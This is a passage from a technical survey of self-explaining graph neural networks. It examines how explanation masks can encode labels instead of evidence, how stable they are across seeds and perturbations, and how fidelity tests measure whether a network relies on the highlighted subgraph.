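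Besides RBGV, they used MNIST superpixels, Mutag and SST2P, a set of sentences about films with positive or negative labels. Each word in a sentence is a node. They added one comma and one full stop to every sentence as isolated nodes with fixed vectors, so the punctuation carries no information about the sentiment. The table describes the explanations they illustrate for each network that learned its task:

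| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | What the explanation highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | one red node for class 0, one blue node for class 1 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | the green and violet nodes for class 0, nothing for class 1 |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | the violet node for class 0, one blue node for class 1 |
| MNIST superpixels | GSAT | 94.7% | the digit and some background |
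| MNIST superpixels | SMGNN | 86.8% | background |
| Mutag | GSAT | 80.6% | single atoms, often carbon or nitrogen |
| Mutag | SMGNN | 77.9% | single atoms, often carbon or hydrogen |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | the whole sentence |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | emotional words |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | comma and full stop if negative, often words like "and" or "of" if positive |

DIR didn't learn the other two tasks, with accuracies of 20.0% on MNIST superpixels and 53.5% on Mutag.

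Four of these cases are clear examples of label encoding: SMGNN on RBGV and MNIST superpixels, and DIR on RBGV and SST2P. On RBGV, SMGNN used a different code from the one in the theorem. It highlighted the two irrelevant nodes for class 0 and nothing for class 1, so the classifier could tell the classes apart by whether the explanation was empty. On MNIST superpixels, SMGNN's average explanation AUC was 43.2, below the 50 expected from guessing, although it varied widely between runs. DIR encoded labels even though the theorems don't cover it.

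The results on Mutag are harder to interpret. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues observe that carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen atoms are weak clues to mutagenicity on their own, and that SMGNN sometimes gives similar explanations for opposite classes. But nobody knows exactly which evidence a network uses on this dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell by visual inspection whether the explanations are faithful.

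GSAT did not clearly encode the label in irrelevant parts of the graph on any of the four datasets. On the digits, its explanation AUC was 82.5, and its explanations covered the whole digit and some of the background around it. On the film sentences, its gates were all close to 1, so the explanation keeps almost the whole sentence and doesn't show which parts matter.

The settings probably contributed to these differences. To get small explanations, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues made SMGNN's penalties on MNIST superpixels and Mutag a hundred times stronger than in their standard runs, and its entropy penalty on RBGV ten times stronger. They cut the share of nodes that DIR keeps from 50% to 1% on RBGV and from 60% to 10% on SST2P. They left GSAT's settings unchanged on all four datasets, and SMGNN's unchanged on SST2P, where SMGNN highlighted emotional words. All four clear cases of label encoding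 therefore come from runs with extra pressure towards small explanations. This fits the argument about compression, but the table gives little evidence of how often label encoding happens at standard settings. Each description also comes from a single training run, except the one for GSAT on SST2P.

A model can be highly accurate even when its subgraphs encode the answer instead of the evidence. Forcing DIR to keep only 1% of the nodes in RBGV, which is a single node in most graphs, lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. One node can't show which colour is in the majority, so the information must come from which node is chosen. Someone who controls the training can also induce such explanations deliberately.

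### Trivial explanations

GSAT's explanations on RBGV have a different problem. For a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, GSAT highlights one blue node. The colour is relevant, but the network can reach 100% accuracy only by comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes, and the explanation doesn't show that comparison.

This is a trivial explanation, the kind that GSAT's loss favours according to the 2025 theorem by Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues. That theorem and the one on label encoding make different assumptions about the classifier, so they don't contradict each other, though they may seem to. The 2025 theorem assumes that the classifier labels every subgraph correctly, as if it were a whole graph. A single blue node has a blue majority, so it belongs to class 1. A single violet node has no blue majority, so this classifier would assign it to class 0, and it could not serve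 as the signal for class 1. The theorem on label encoding allows the classifier to use the violet node as a signal for either class.

The single blue node fails as an explanation because it is neither sufficient nor necessary for the label. A graph with only that node and the three red ones has a red majority, and removing the node from the full graph still leaves four blue nodes against three red ones. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues also prove that an explanation's faithfulness score can be above zero only if the explanation overlaps every minimal subgraph that guarantees the label no matter how much of the rest of the graph we add back. Here each such subgraph consists of four of the five blue nodes. One of these subgraphs leaves out the highlighted node, so the score is zero.

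By the same rule, an explanation that shows only one nitro group in a molecule with two gets a faithfulness score of zero. Unlike the violet node in RBGV, which shows no cause, this explanation shows a real cause and omits a second, so a score of zero isn't always as serious as it sounds.

### Earlier cases in text

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) had described the same failure in text models several years earlier, calling it degeneration. In these models, one network selects a few words, called a rationale, and another predicts the label from them. In the paper's simplest example, the rationale is the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. It is short and predicts the label perfectly, but the word itself is irrelevant. A model could also encode the label by selecting full stops for positive texts and commas for negative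 ones.

Yu, Chang and colleagues looked for this problem in reviews of the appearance of beers, using an earlier method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola with a strict limit on the number of words. The method tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". They suspect that the model had divided the colours into a positive and a negative group and used them as a code. The evidence is only suggestive, because some colours may really go with better ratings. Accuracy fell from 82.3% with the full text to 76.4% with the selected words, which at least shows that those words were a poor substitute for the review.

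Their remedy adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the rationale leaves out. With $L_p$ for the loss of the ordinary predictor, $L_c$ for the loss of the complement predictor and $h$ for a margin, the network that selects the words receives the penalty

$$\max(0,\ L_p - L_c + h)$$

The penalty is zero only if the unselected words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least the margin. If the rationale is a comma, all the informative words are unselected, so the complement predictor does well and the penalty applies.

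They also tested a variant that predicts the label from the full text before it selects any words. This makes label encoding easier, because the selecting network starts with the answer. The table gives results for the beer reviews on a balanced version of the task, where the full text gives an accuracy of 87.1%:

| Method | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
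| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same with the complement penalty | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label predicted first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same with the complement penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the complement penalty, the variant that predicts the label first was nearly as accurate as using the full text, but its unselected words were more informative than those left over from a random selection. It had apparently learned to avoid selecting the evidence. The penalty removed most of this effect and reduced accuracy by 1.7 points.

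### Earlier cases in images

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of the result for inputs with a fixed list of features, such as the pixels of an image. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Under these assumptions, the optimal explanation contains at most one feature, whose position alone can identify the class.

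The theorem for graphs needs stronger conditions because nodes have no fixed positions. The classifier has to recognise a node by its features or its surroundings, and a node can serve as a signal only in graphs that contain it.

The explanation method L2X showed the effect clearly on handwritten digits. When limited to one pixel per image, it classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. To test whether the pixel contained any evidence, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. EVAL-X never received the masks of the method under test, so it couldn't learn the code. Given L2X's single pixel, EVAL-X classified 11.4% of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

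Their remedy, REAL-X, applies the same idea during training. The classifier learns only from random masks, and the extractor then has to find pixels that are informative to this classifier. On the digits, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

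BASE-X is the most informative comparison for REAL-X because it uses the same optimisation procedure but trains the classifier together with the extractor. But its size penalty was twice as strong, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays for an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked best, with an average of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29.

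They also describe a partial form of label encoding that is harder to notice, which can occur when one feature determines which other features matter. For example, a heart scan may best predict a patient's survival if a blood test for heart injury is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if the test is normal. The extractor can use the blood test to select the appropriate image and then leave the test out, since the choice of image already reveals its result. Everything in the explanation is then relevant, but a deciding factor is missing. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the jointly trained methods did so in only 24% to 62% of cases. A mask on a molecule could similarly omit a chemical group that determined which other part of the molecule mattered.

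### Whether the remedies carry over to graphs

The complement penalty would catch the simplest code in RBGV. If the explanation is the violet node, all the red and blue nodes remain outside it, and the complement predictor can count them. But the penalty doesn't force the extractor to include all the evidence. In the graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, the extractor could select two blue nodes. That leaves three of each colour, so no predictor can recover the majority from the remaining nodes. The explanation avoids the penalty but omits six of the eight nodes that the extractor had to count.

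Azzolin, Teso and colleagues are also sceptical of this remedy. They warn that it encourages the extractor to include redundant and misleadingly correlated material, and they note that DIR, a related method, still encoded labels. The comparison with DIR isn't very strong evidence, because DIR mainly requires that the prediction not depend on the discarded part, and a classifier that reads only the signalling node satisfies that requirement. The complement penalty instead requires the discarded part to be uninformative, which selecting the signalling node alone can't achieve.

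They object to REAL-X because deleting random nodes can change a graph's true label, which would give the classifier contradictory training examples. This happens often in a counting task. If each node in the graph with five blue nodes and three red ones has a 50% chance of being kept, blue no longer outnumbers red in 36% of draws, but the training label is still 1. But REAL-X's classifier is supposed to estimate the probability of the original label from whatever remains visible, so it should learn to be uncertain about such graphs. It should be equally uncertain when it receives only a violet node, which would make the code useless. The drawback is that the extractor would have to select many nodes before the classifier became confident, though this is appropriate when the label depends on a count.

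Random masks may also produce too few small subgraphs for the classifier to learn from. If they keep each atom of a 30-atom molecule with probability 0.5, only about one mask in 6,200 leaves five atoms or fewer. The classifier would therefore train on almost no subgraphs as small as a nitro group, and its predictions for them could be unreliable. Training with a range of keep probabilities would give it more small subgraphs.

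## Reading off the subgraph and checking that it is stable

A trained mask gives every edge a score, but users usually want a subgraph, so someone has to decide which scores are high enough to keep an edge. This decision can change the explanation as much as the training did. The subgraph may also depend on the random seed, or on details of the graph that have no effect on the prediction. To check for this, one can retrain with other seeds, feed the explanation back to the model, and make small changes to the graph.

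### From scores to a subgraph

Suppose GSAT, with its prior at 0.7, scores the 30 bonds of a molecule that has one nitro group. The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds score 0.96, the bond from the nitro group to the rest of the molecule scores 0.85, and the other 27 bonds score about 0.7. The usual rules give very different subgraphs:

| Rule | Bonds kept |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 30 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 3 |
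| Threshold of 0.9 | 2 |
| Ten highest scores | 10 |
| One random draw | about 22 |

A threshold that works well for one method can be useless for another. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several self-explaining GNNs on the mutagenicity data. The average edge score was 0.89 for GAT, an attention-based network with no compression penalty, 0.44 for GSAT and 0.21 for SMGNN. All three ranked the annotated bonds well, with AUCs between 92 and 99, so their scores differed more in level than in order.

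A top-$k$ rule keeps the $k$ highest scores, whatever their level, but it fixes the subgraph's size in advance. With $k = 10$ in the example, seven of the ten bonds are included only to reach that size, and tiny differences between scores near 0.7 determine which seven.

A single random draw is the least useful way to read off the subgraph, because two draws from this same mask would share only about 16 bonds. Most self-explaining GNNs sample gates during training but use the scores themselves afterwards.

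The subgraph can also be hard, with every kept edge at full weight, or soft, with each kept edge weighted by its score. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, describes a soft version that keeps the top scores and sets the rest to zero. The two versions can lead to different predictions. The four-node network predicts class 1 when the readout exceeds 12. Keeping only c–d gives a readout of 11.5 at a weight of 0.5 and 15 at full weight, so only the hard subgraph leads to class 1.

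*BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, warns that a nearly uniform soft mask can score as highly faithful because it passes on almost the whole input. Converting soft masks to hard ones doesn't necessarily solve this. *Zorro* (2021), which presents an explainer that selects nodes outright, tested three conversion rules on other methods' masks, and the explanations were dense under all three.

### The cut-off can change the label

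A subgraph doesn't explain a prediction if the network gives it a different label. Himmelhuber et al. tested how often this happens when GNNExplainer's masks are cut to six edges, the number in a planted house. For nodes at the top of a house, the label changed in 66% of cases. Over the whole dataset, it changed in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer and 18% for PGExplainer.

The six highest-ranked edges included only 65% of the expected ones, even though the rankings had an AUC of 98 for the top nodes. The AUC was still high because most edges are irrelevant and many of them are easy to rank low. Keeping 20 edges raised the share to 98%, but at least 14 of those edges were surplus.

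Himmelhuber et al. recommend checking the label after the cut and moving on to the next-best subgraph if the label has changed. This is a sensible minimum, but stopping at the smallest subgraph that preserves the label again risks hindsight bias. Reporting the label over a range of cut-offs avoids this and shows how much the explanation depends on its size.

They also object to setting the cut-off from the size of the planted motif, because users don't know that size for real data. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the expected size as a reference when it compares explainers, since some produce sparse masks and others give weight to almost every edge. This is reasonable for a benchmark but doesn't help with a new molecule. Comparisons still need a common size. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), GNNExplainer's fidelity score on MUTAG rose from 0.22 to 0.32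 when the size budget went from 6 to 12. Two papers with different budgets could therefore report scores for the same explainer that differ by almost half.

### Retraining with other random seeds

The first check for a post-hoc explainer is to rerun it with a new seed while keeping the network fixed, so that any difference comes from the explainer. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) did this with three seeds and explanations of size 10. GNNExplainer's Jaccard overlap was around 0.5. This is the number of elements two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two ten-edge explanations with that overlap share about seven edges.

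Training a self-explaining GNN with a new random seed changes the network as well as the mask. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attribute the disagreement between such runs to redundancy, the surplus edges that a weak compression penalty leaves in the explanation.

SMGNN's size penalty, which is the average edge score multiplied by a weight $\beta$, shows how this happens. With $\beta = 0.01$ and 25 edges, raising an irrelevant edge's score from 0 to 1 adds only 0.0004 to the loss. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on that score to fall, so the starting weights and the noise largely determine its final value, and another run leaves different surplus edges.

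This is hard to fix with a stronger penalty, because one weight has to suit graphs with different amounts of relevant structure. Practitioners also tend to choose the weight by validation accuracy, which surplus edges barely affect. Tai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is difficult to eliminate, and instead recommend a simple ensemble that combines the explanations from several trained models.

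Averaging works well when the scores of irrelevant edges vary independently between runs. Suppose a graph has 20 irrelevant edges, and each run gives a high score to a random 30% of them. A single explanation then contains six irrelevant edges. The chance that a particular irrelevant edge scores high in all five of a set of five runs is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%, so the relevant edges, which score high every time, tend to have the highest average scores.

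In 2026 work on self-consistency, Tai and colleagues measured how much SMGNN's explanations differed between seeds. On molecules with annotated benzene rings, averaging lowered their disagreement score from 16.1 to 8.6 and raised the explanation AUC from 84.4 to 91.4. An ensemble of five models takes about five times the computation of one.

Redundancy is probably not the only reason runs disagree. Under a strong penalty, each run may keep only one of two interchangeable nitro groups, so runs can disagree even when their explanations have no surplus edges. Equally accurate models can also rely on different evidence, as *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* describes for predictive models in general.

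It therefore helps to check which edges differ between runs before averaging. If the same core edges appear in every run and only the edges around them change, redundancy is a likely cause, and averaging should remove most of the changing edges. If whole patterns replace one another from run to run, there may be several valid explanations. The average then describes the models as a set but may not describe any one of them.

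*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* cautions that a standard deviation from three seeds gives only the order of magnitude of the noise.

### Feeding the explanation back to the same model

The second check needs only one model. The extractor computes a mask from the graph, the user applies that mask, and the extractor computes a second mask from the result:

$$M^{(1)} = q(G), \qquad M^{(2)} = q\left(G \odot M^{(1)}\right)$$

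If the two masks agree, the explanation is self-consistent. Tai and colleagues found that the masks of existing self-explaining GNNs often disagree, mostly on edges outside the expected explanation.

The weights of the model haven't changed, so the difference must come from the input. Masking the messages changes the node vectors from which the extractor computes its scores. In the four-node network, suppose the first mask gives c–d a weight of 1, a–b 0.5, and a–c and b–c 0.2 each. The node values change as follows:

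| Node | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1.4 |
| b | 3 | 0.9 |
| c | 8 | 7.2 |
| d | 7 | 7 |

The score of a–b now depends on 1.4 and 0.9 instead of 3 and 3, so it can change a lot. The values that determine the score of c–d have hardly changed.

Tai and colleagues propose that training gives some edges a signal from their end nodes that keeps their scores high or low regardless of the neighbourhood. The edges that change on the second pass lack this signal, so their scores depend on the neighbourhood. They acknowledge that they infer these groups from the edges' behaviour and haven't proved that this is the cause.

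Important edges might look stable for a simpler reason. The extractor's last step is a sigmoid, which is nearly flat where its output is close to 1. Reducing the sigmoid's input by 1 lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.27, but a score of 0.99 only to 0.97. An edge with a very high score can therefore look stable even if its neighbourhood affects the sigmoid's input as much as it would for any other edge.

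### Sweeping the penalty strength

Tai and colleagues also argue that the compression penalty determines which edges get a signal. A weak penalty allows surplus edges. A stronger one lowers the scores of unimportant edges, and one that is too strong also removes the signal from important edges.

Their formal support for this is thin. They derive a condition for staying within a total score budget with probability $q$, and it charges each edge without a signal

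$$\mu_c + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average score of such edges. With $\mu_c = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, the charge is 2, although no edge can score above 1. By this accounting, an edge without a signal uses more of the budget than an edge with a firmly high score. The condition then gives no reason why a tighter budget would turn high-scoring edges into edges without a signal.

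The experiment is more convincing. They trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with different penalty weights and measured how much each edge's score and its neighbours' scores changed on the second pass. A high correlation between the two changes means that an edge's score tends to change with its neighbours' scores.

At low weights, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for important ones, and accuracy was around 95% to 97%. At a weight of 0.5, the correlation for important edges was substantially higher than at low weights, and accuracy fell to about 93%. At a weight of 1, important edges could correlate with their surroundings more strongly than unimportant edges did, and accuracy was 81%.

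A sweep like this can find the upper limit for the penalty, because accuracy falls once the mask starts to remove evidence the prediction depends on. Surplus edges barely change accuracy, so the sweep can't find the lower limit, and comparing masks from different seeds is a better test for that. The numbers come from one method on one synthetic dataset and shouldn't be used as defaults elsewhere.

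### Training for self-consistency

In their earlier 2026 paper, Tai and colleagues turned the second check into a training objective. They first trained the network normally, then froze its GNN encoder and fine-tuned the extractor and classifier with an extra loss, $|M^{(1)} - M^{(2)}|$.

They present self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, which they define as $f(G_S) = f(G)$, meaning that the prediction stays the same when the model receives only its explanation. This doesn't strictly follow, because the first mask could keep two nitro groups and the second only one without changing the label. The reverse does hold for strict on/off masks, because if the second mask equals the first, the classifier receives the same subgraph both times. But an unchanged prediction shows only that the subgraph is sufficient for this model.

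The extra loss can also make explanations worse when there is no compression penalty. On the mutagenicity data, it lowered GAT's explanation AUC from 91.7 to 81.8, while the average edge score rose to 99.99%. The mask kept practically every edge, so feeding it back changed nothing and the explanation scored almost perfectly on the self-consistency test. With a size penalty added, the AUC was 98.3 and the average score was below 10%.

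### The Self-Denoising correction

Self-Denoising, the method in the later paper by Tai and colleagues, uses the second pass without retraining the extractor. If an edge's score is $m^{(1)}$ on the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ on the second, the corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\left(0,\ (1 - \eta\,\Delta)\, m^{(1)}\right), \qquad \Delta = \left|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}\right|$$

The strength $\eta$ determines how much an unstable edge loses. Suppose an important edge scores 0.80 and changes by 0.02, while an irrelevant edge scores 0.85 and changes by 0.30. The first mask ranks them in the wrong order. The correction reverses the order when

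$$\eta > \frac{0.85 - 0.80}{0.85 \times 0.30 - 0.80 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.05}{0.239} \approx 0.21$$

At $\eta = 0.5$, the scores become 0.79 for the important edge and 0.72 for the irrelevant one.

The correction can only lower scores. If the first pass misses an important edge and the second pass finds it, the correction penalizes the change and lowers the edge's score further. A high correction strength can also push a slightly unstable important edge below an irrelevant edge that happens to be stable. To choose the strength, Tai and colleagues retrain only the classifier for ten epochs on the corrected explanations and compare validation accuracy. They found that values of 0.5 or 1 usually worked well.

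With a graph isomorphism network, the correction raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four methods and four datasets. The gains were small where the AUC was already close to 100, and largest on the benzene data:

| Method | Original AUC | With Self-Denoising | With self-consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| CAL | 77.6 | 79.1 | 88.7 |
| SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
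| GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 |

Self-Denoising adds only 4% to 6% to the computation, so it is worth trying before an ensemble. Applying it before averaging also worked better than averaging alone, which suggests that the two methods remove partly different errors.

A higher AUC doesn't guarantee that the corrected mask is closer to what the network used. For CAL on the benzene data with a different GNN design, GraphSAGE, the AUC rose from 91.2 to 92.8, but the share of graphs whose predicted class changed when the model received only the explanation also rose, from 6% to 15%. Tai and colleagues attribute this second increase to distribution shift, because CAL normally predicts from the whole graph. That may be right, but we would also expect this result if the correction removed edges that the network relied on.

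### Making small changes to the graph

The third check is to alter the graph slightly, for example by adding or removing an edge, and explain the prediction again. Hajiramezanali, Maleki and colleagues argue in *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* that a key requirement for post-hoc methods is to give similar explanations for slightly different graphs when the output stays the same. If the prediction changes, the explanation usually should too. Yuan and colleagues add that the right amount of change is hard to choose because graphs are sensitive to small edits, and moving even one bond can produce a different compound.

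Explanations can be very sensitive to changes chosen to disrupt them. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for small edits to a graph that would alter the output of mask-based explainers while the network still predicted correctly. The edits had to keep the edges of the original explanation in the graph and leave the graph's overall structure similar. Changing two edges could replace 70% of the edges in the explanation.

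This is a worst case, so it doesn't measure how much an explanation changes under ordinary errors in the data. It matters most when someone has a reason to mislead the user. Li and colleagues give the example of a malicious account on a social network that adds connections to normal users. The GNN still flags the account, but the explanation may now point to the normal users.

A better test for ordinary use is to make several small random changes to the input graph, discard those that alter the prediction, and count how often each edge stays in the explanation.

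Some changes in the explanation are legitimate. In the four-node network, c–d is the only single edge that preserves class 1. Adding an edge between b and d raises the readout from 21 to 26 and leaves the label unchanged. The new edge alone gives a readout of 13, which exceeds 12, so it also preserves class 1. An explainer that switches from c–d to b–d has therefore found another correct smallest subgraph.

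### Stable explanations can still be wrong

A mask that keeps every edge passes all three checks, so reports of an explanation's stability must also give its size. Even a small explanation that passes them can fail to show the evidence behind the prediction.

The network that counts red and blue nodes encodes its answer by selecting a violet or a green node. Adding an edge between two red nodes changes neither the counts nor the selected node, so the explanation is stable under that change. Retraining exposes the code only if another run uses a different one. Feeding the violet node back into the extractor may also expose it, since there are no longer any red or blue nodes to count. However, an extractor that selects the violet node whenever it receives that node alone would pass this test. Self-consistency training rewards this behaviour because its extra loss compares the two masks without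 testing whether either contains the evidence.

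## Testing whether the network uses the subgraph

To find out whether a subgraph leaves out evidence behind the prediction, we have to change the graph and run the network again. The most common test instead compares the mask with a pattern people expect.

### Agreement with an expected pattern

Most of the AUCs in the previous sections come from comparing the mask's scores with an annotation, such as the nitro groups in a molecule. This calculation doesn't involve running the network, so the same mask gets the same AUC for two networks that rely on different evidence, even though it can't be faithful to both. The AUC therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

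*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) objects to benchmarks with planted patterns because a network may solve them without using those patterns. A high score can also be too easy to get. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* points out that on some existing datasets a random node or edge is enough to recover the expected explanation.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues show that an explanation can match the expected subgraph and still omit features the network needs. They coloured two corner patches of each handwritten digit image with a colour specific to the digit's class. The explanations from two networks, SMGNN and GSAT, matched the digit and its immediate surroundings with F1 scores of about 99%. When they swapped the patches' colours for those of another class, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. When they blacked out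 the digit instead, accuracy fell to about 9%, no better than guessing. Both networks needed the digit and the colours, but the explanations showed only the digit.

Comparing a mask with an expected pattern is a good test of faithfulness only if the network cannot solve the task any other way. In the star graphs of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, a network that is always right must count the edges of both colours, so a mask that omits one colour is incomplete. With real data, researchers can rarely be sure that the network has to use the expected pattern.

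### Keeping or removing the subgraph

The standard tests that do run the network are two fidelity scores. With $S_i$ for the explanation of graph $G_i$ and $y_i$ for its label, they are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P(y_i \mid G_i) - P(y_i \mid S_i)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P(y_i \mid G_i) - P(y_i \mid G_i \setminus S_i)\right]$$

Fid− compares the network's output on the full graph with its output on the explanation alone, so a low value indicates that the explanation is sufficient. Fid+ instead uses what remains of the graph after the explanation is removed, so a high value indicates that the explanation is necessary.

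Suppose the four-node network gives class 1 a probability of 1 when the readout exceeds 12 and 0 otherwise. Keeping only c–d gives a readout of 15, and removing only c–d gives 14. Both Fid− and Fid+ are therefore 0, so the edge is sufficient but not necessary. If the explanation is all four edges, Fid− is still 0 and Fid+ is 1, the best possible result on both scores. Neither score means much unless we also know the explanation's size.

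When the goal is to explain a network, the label should be the one the network predicted. Some versions use the true label instead, including the one Christiansen and colleagues define, which counts only whether each prediction is right or wrong. If the full graph leads to one wrong class and the explanation to another, their Fid− is 0 even though the prediction changed. Averaging signed differences causes another problem, because a rise of 0.3 on one graph cancels a fall of 0.3 on another.

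*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a combined score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. But averages over a dataset don't show whether the same explanations pass both tests. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* uses the joint probability instead, with the lower bound

$$P(\text{sufficient and necessary}) \geq \max\left(0,\ P(\text{sufficient}) + P(\text{necessary}) - 1\right)$$

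If 80% of explanations are sufficient and 70% are necessary, the share that is both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. When we can run both tests on every graph, we can count the explanations that pass both.

A fidelity score also needs a baseline. Christiansen and colleagues compared the explanations of several self-explaining GNNs with random subgraphs of the same size, and in many cases the random ones did as well or better. One network, which classifies graphs by their similarity to learned prototypes, was 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs, but its explanations had a Fid− of 0.59 and a Fid+ of 0.01, while random subgraphs scored 0.50 on both. A variant of the same network had a much better Fid− than random subgraphs (0.21 against 0.57) but almost the same Fid+ (0.58 against 0.56), so its Fid+ is little evidence that the explanations were necessary for the predictions.

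### Deleting less at a time

Both scores are vulnerable to distribution shift. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) give the example of an isolated nitro group, which has only two bonds, far fewer than an ordinary molecule.

Their remedy is to delete only a few edges at random. Let $E_\alpha$ be a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. The randomised scores are

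$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid G) - P\big(y \mid S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid G) - P\big(y \mid G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)\right]$$

Setting $\alpha_2 = 0$ and $\alpha_1 = 1$ gives the original scores. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, so each draw keeps about 90% of the edges outside the explanation, or removes about 10% of the edges inside it. They average over 50 draws.

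To compare the scores, they damaged the expected patterns step by step, removing some of the correct edges and adding irrelevant ones. They then measured the rank correlation between each score and the explanation's distance from the expected pattern. A good Fid+ should fall as the distance grows, for a correlation of −1, and a good Fid− should rise, for a correlation of +1. Some of their results, for a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph isomorphism network (GIN):

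| Network and dataset | Fid+ | Randomised Fid+ | Fid− | Randomised Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The randomised scores are much more consistent, but they are again judged against the expected pattern. On Tree-Grid, every score ran opposite to the expected direction for the graph isomorphism network. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a failure of the scores and suggest that the network generalises poorly on that task. But the network may not use the grid, in which case the scores are right and the expected pattern is not a valid test of them. Tan and colleagues also support their measures of necessity and sufficiency by their correlation with expected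 explanations.

Gentle deletion also makes the tests easier to pass. In the molecule with two nitro groups, either group is enough for the label. If the explanation is empty and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, a given group loses at least one of its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in 19% of draws, and both groups do in 3.6%. The empty explanation therefore has a nearly perfect randomised Fid− of 0.036.

The randomised Fid+ also depends on the explanation's size. If the label flips whenever any edge of the explanation is missing, the score with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ is 0.19 for a two-edge explanation and 0.47 for a six-edge house, although both are fully necessary.

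Another way to deal with unfamiliar graphs is to change the network. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes it on randomly masked inputs before the test, so that incomplete inputs are familiar. *GInX-Eval* removes the highlighted edges and retrains the network to measure how informative they were. This is slightly different from testing whether the original network used those edges, because the retrained network may use evidence that the original ignored. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and only the first is removed, accuracy can recover completely even though the original network relied on the first.

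### Swapping the rest of the graph and scrambling the mask

Two other tests avoid shrinking the graph. A complement swap keeps the explanation and replaces everything else with the corresponding part of another graph. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues define the degree of sufficiency for a chosen distribution of such changes as

$$\mathrm{Suf}(S) = \exp\left(-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(G) \neq f(G')\}\right]\right)$$

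Here $G'$ is the altered graph and $f$ is the whole network. The score is 1 if no change affects the label and 0.37 if every change does, so a value of 0.4 is close to the worst possible result.

Chen, Bian and colleagues tested GSAT's counterfactual fidelity by randomizing the mask's gate values while keeping the graph unchanged. If the prediction changes a lot, the classifier responds to the gate values, but the highlighted parts may still not contain the evidence.

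### One graph through all the tests

The red-and-blue counting task shows a gap in each test. Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue ones, one green and one violet. The network predicts class 0, meaning there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and gives the green node as its explanation. As in the label-encoding example, the extractor counts the red and blue nodes and signals the result by selecting the green or violet node.

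| Test | What the network receives | Output | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | the green node alone | class 0 | sufficient |
| Randomised Fid− | all seven nodes, fewer edges | class 0 | sufficient |
| Complement swap | the green node and the rest of another class 0 graph | class 0 | sufficient |
| Fid+ | everything except the green node | undecided | necessary |
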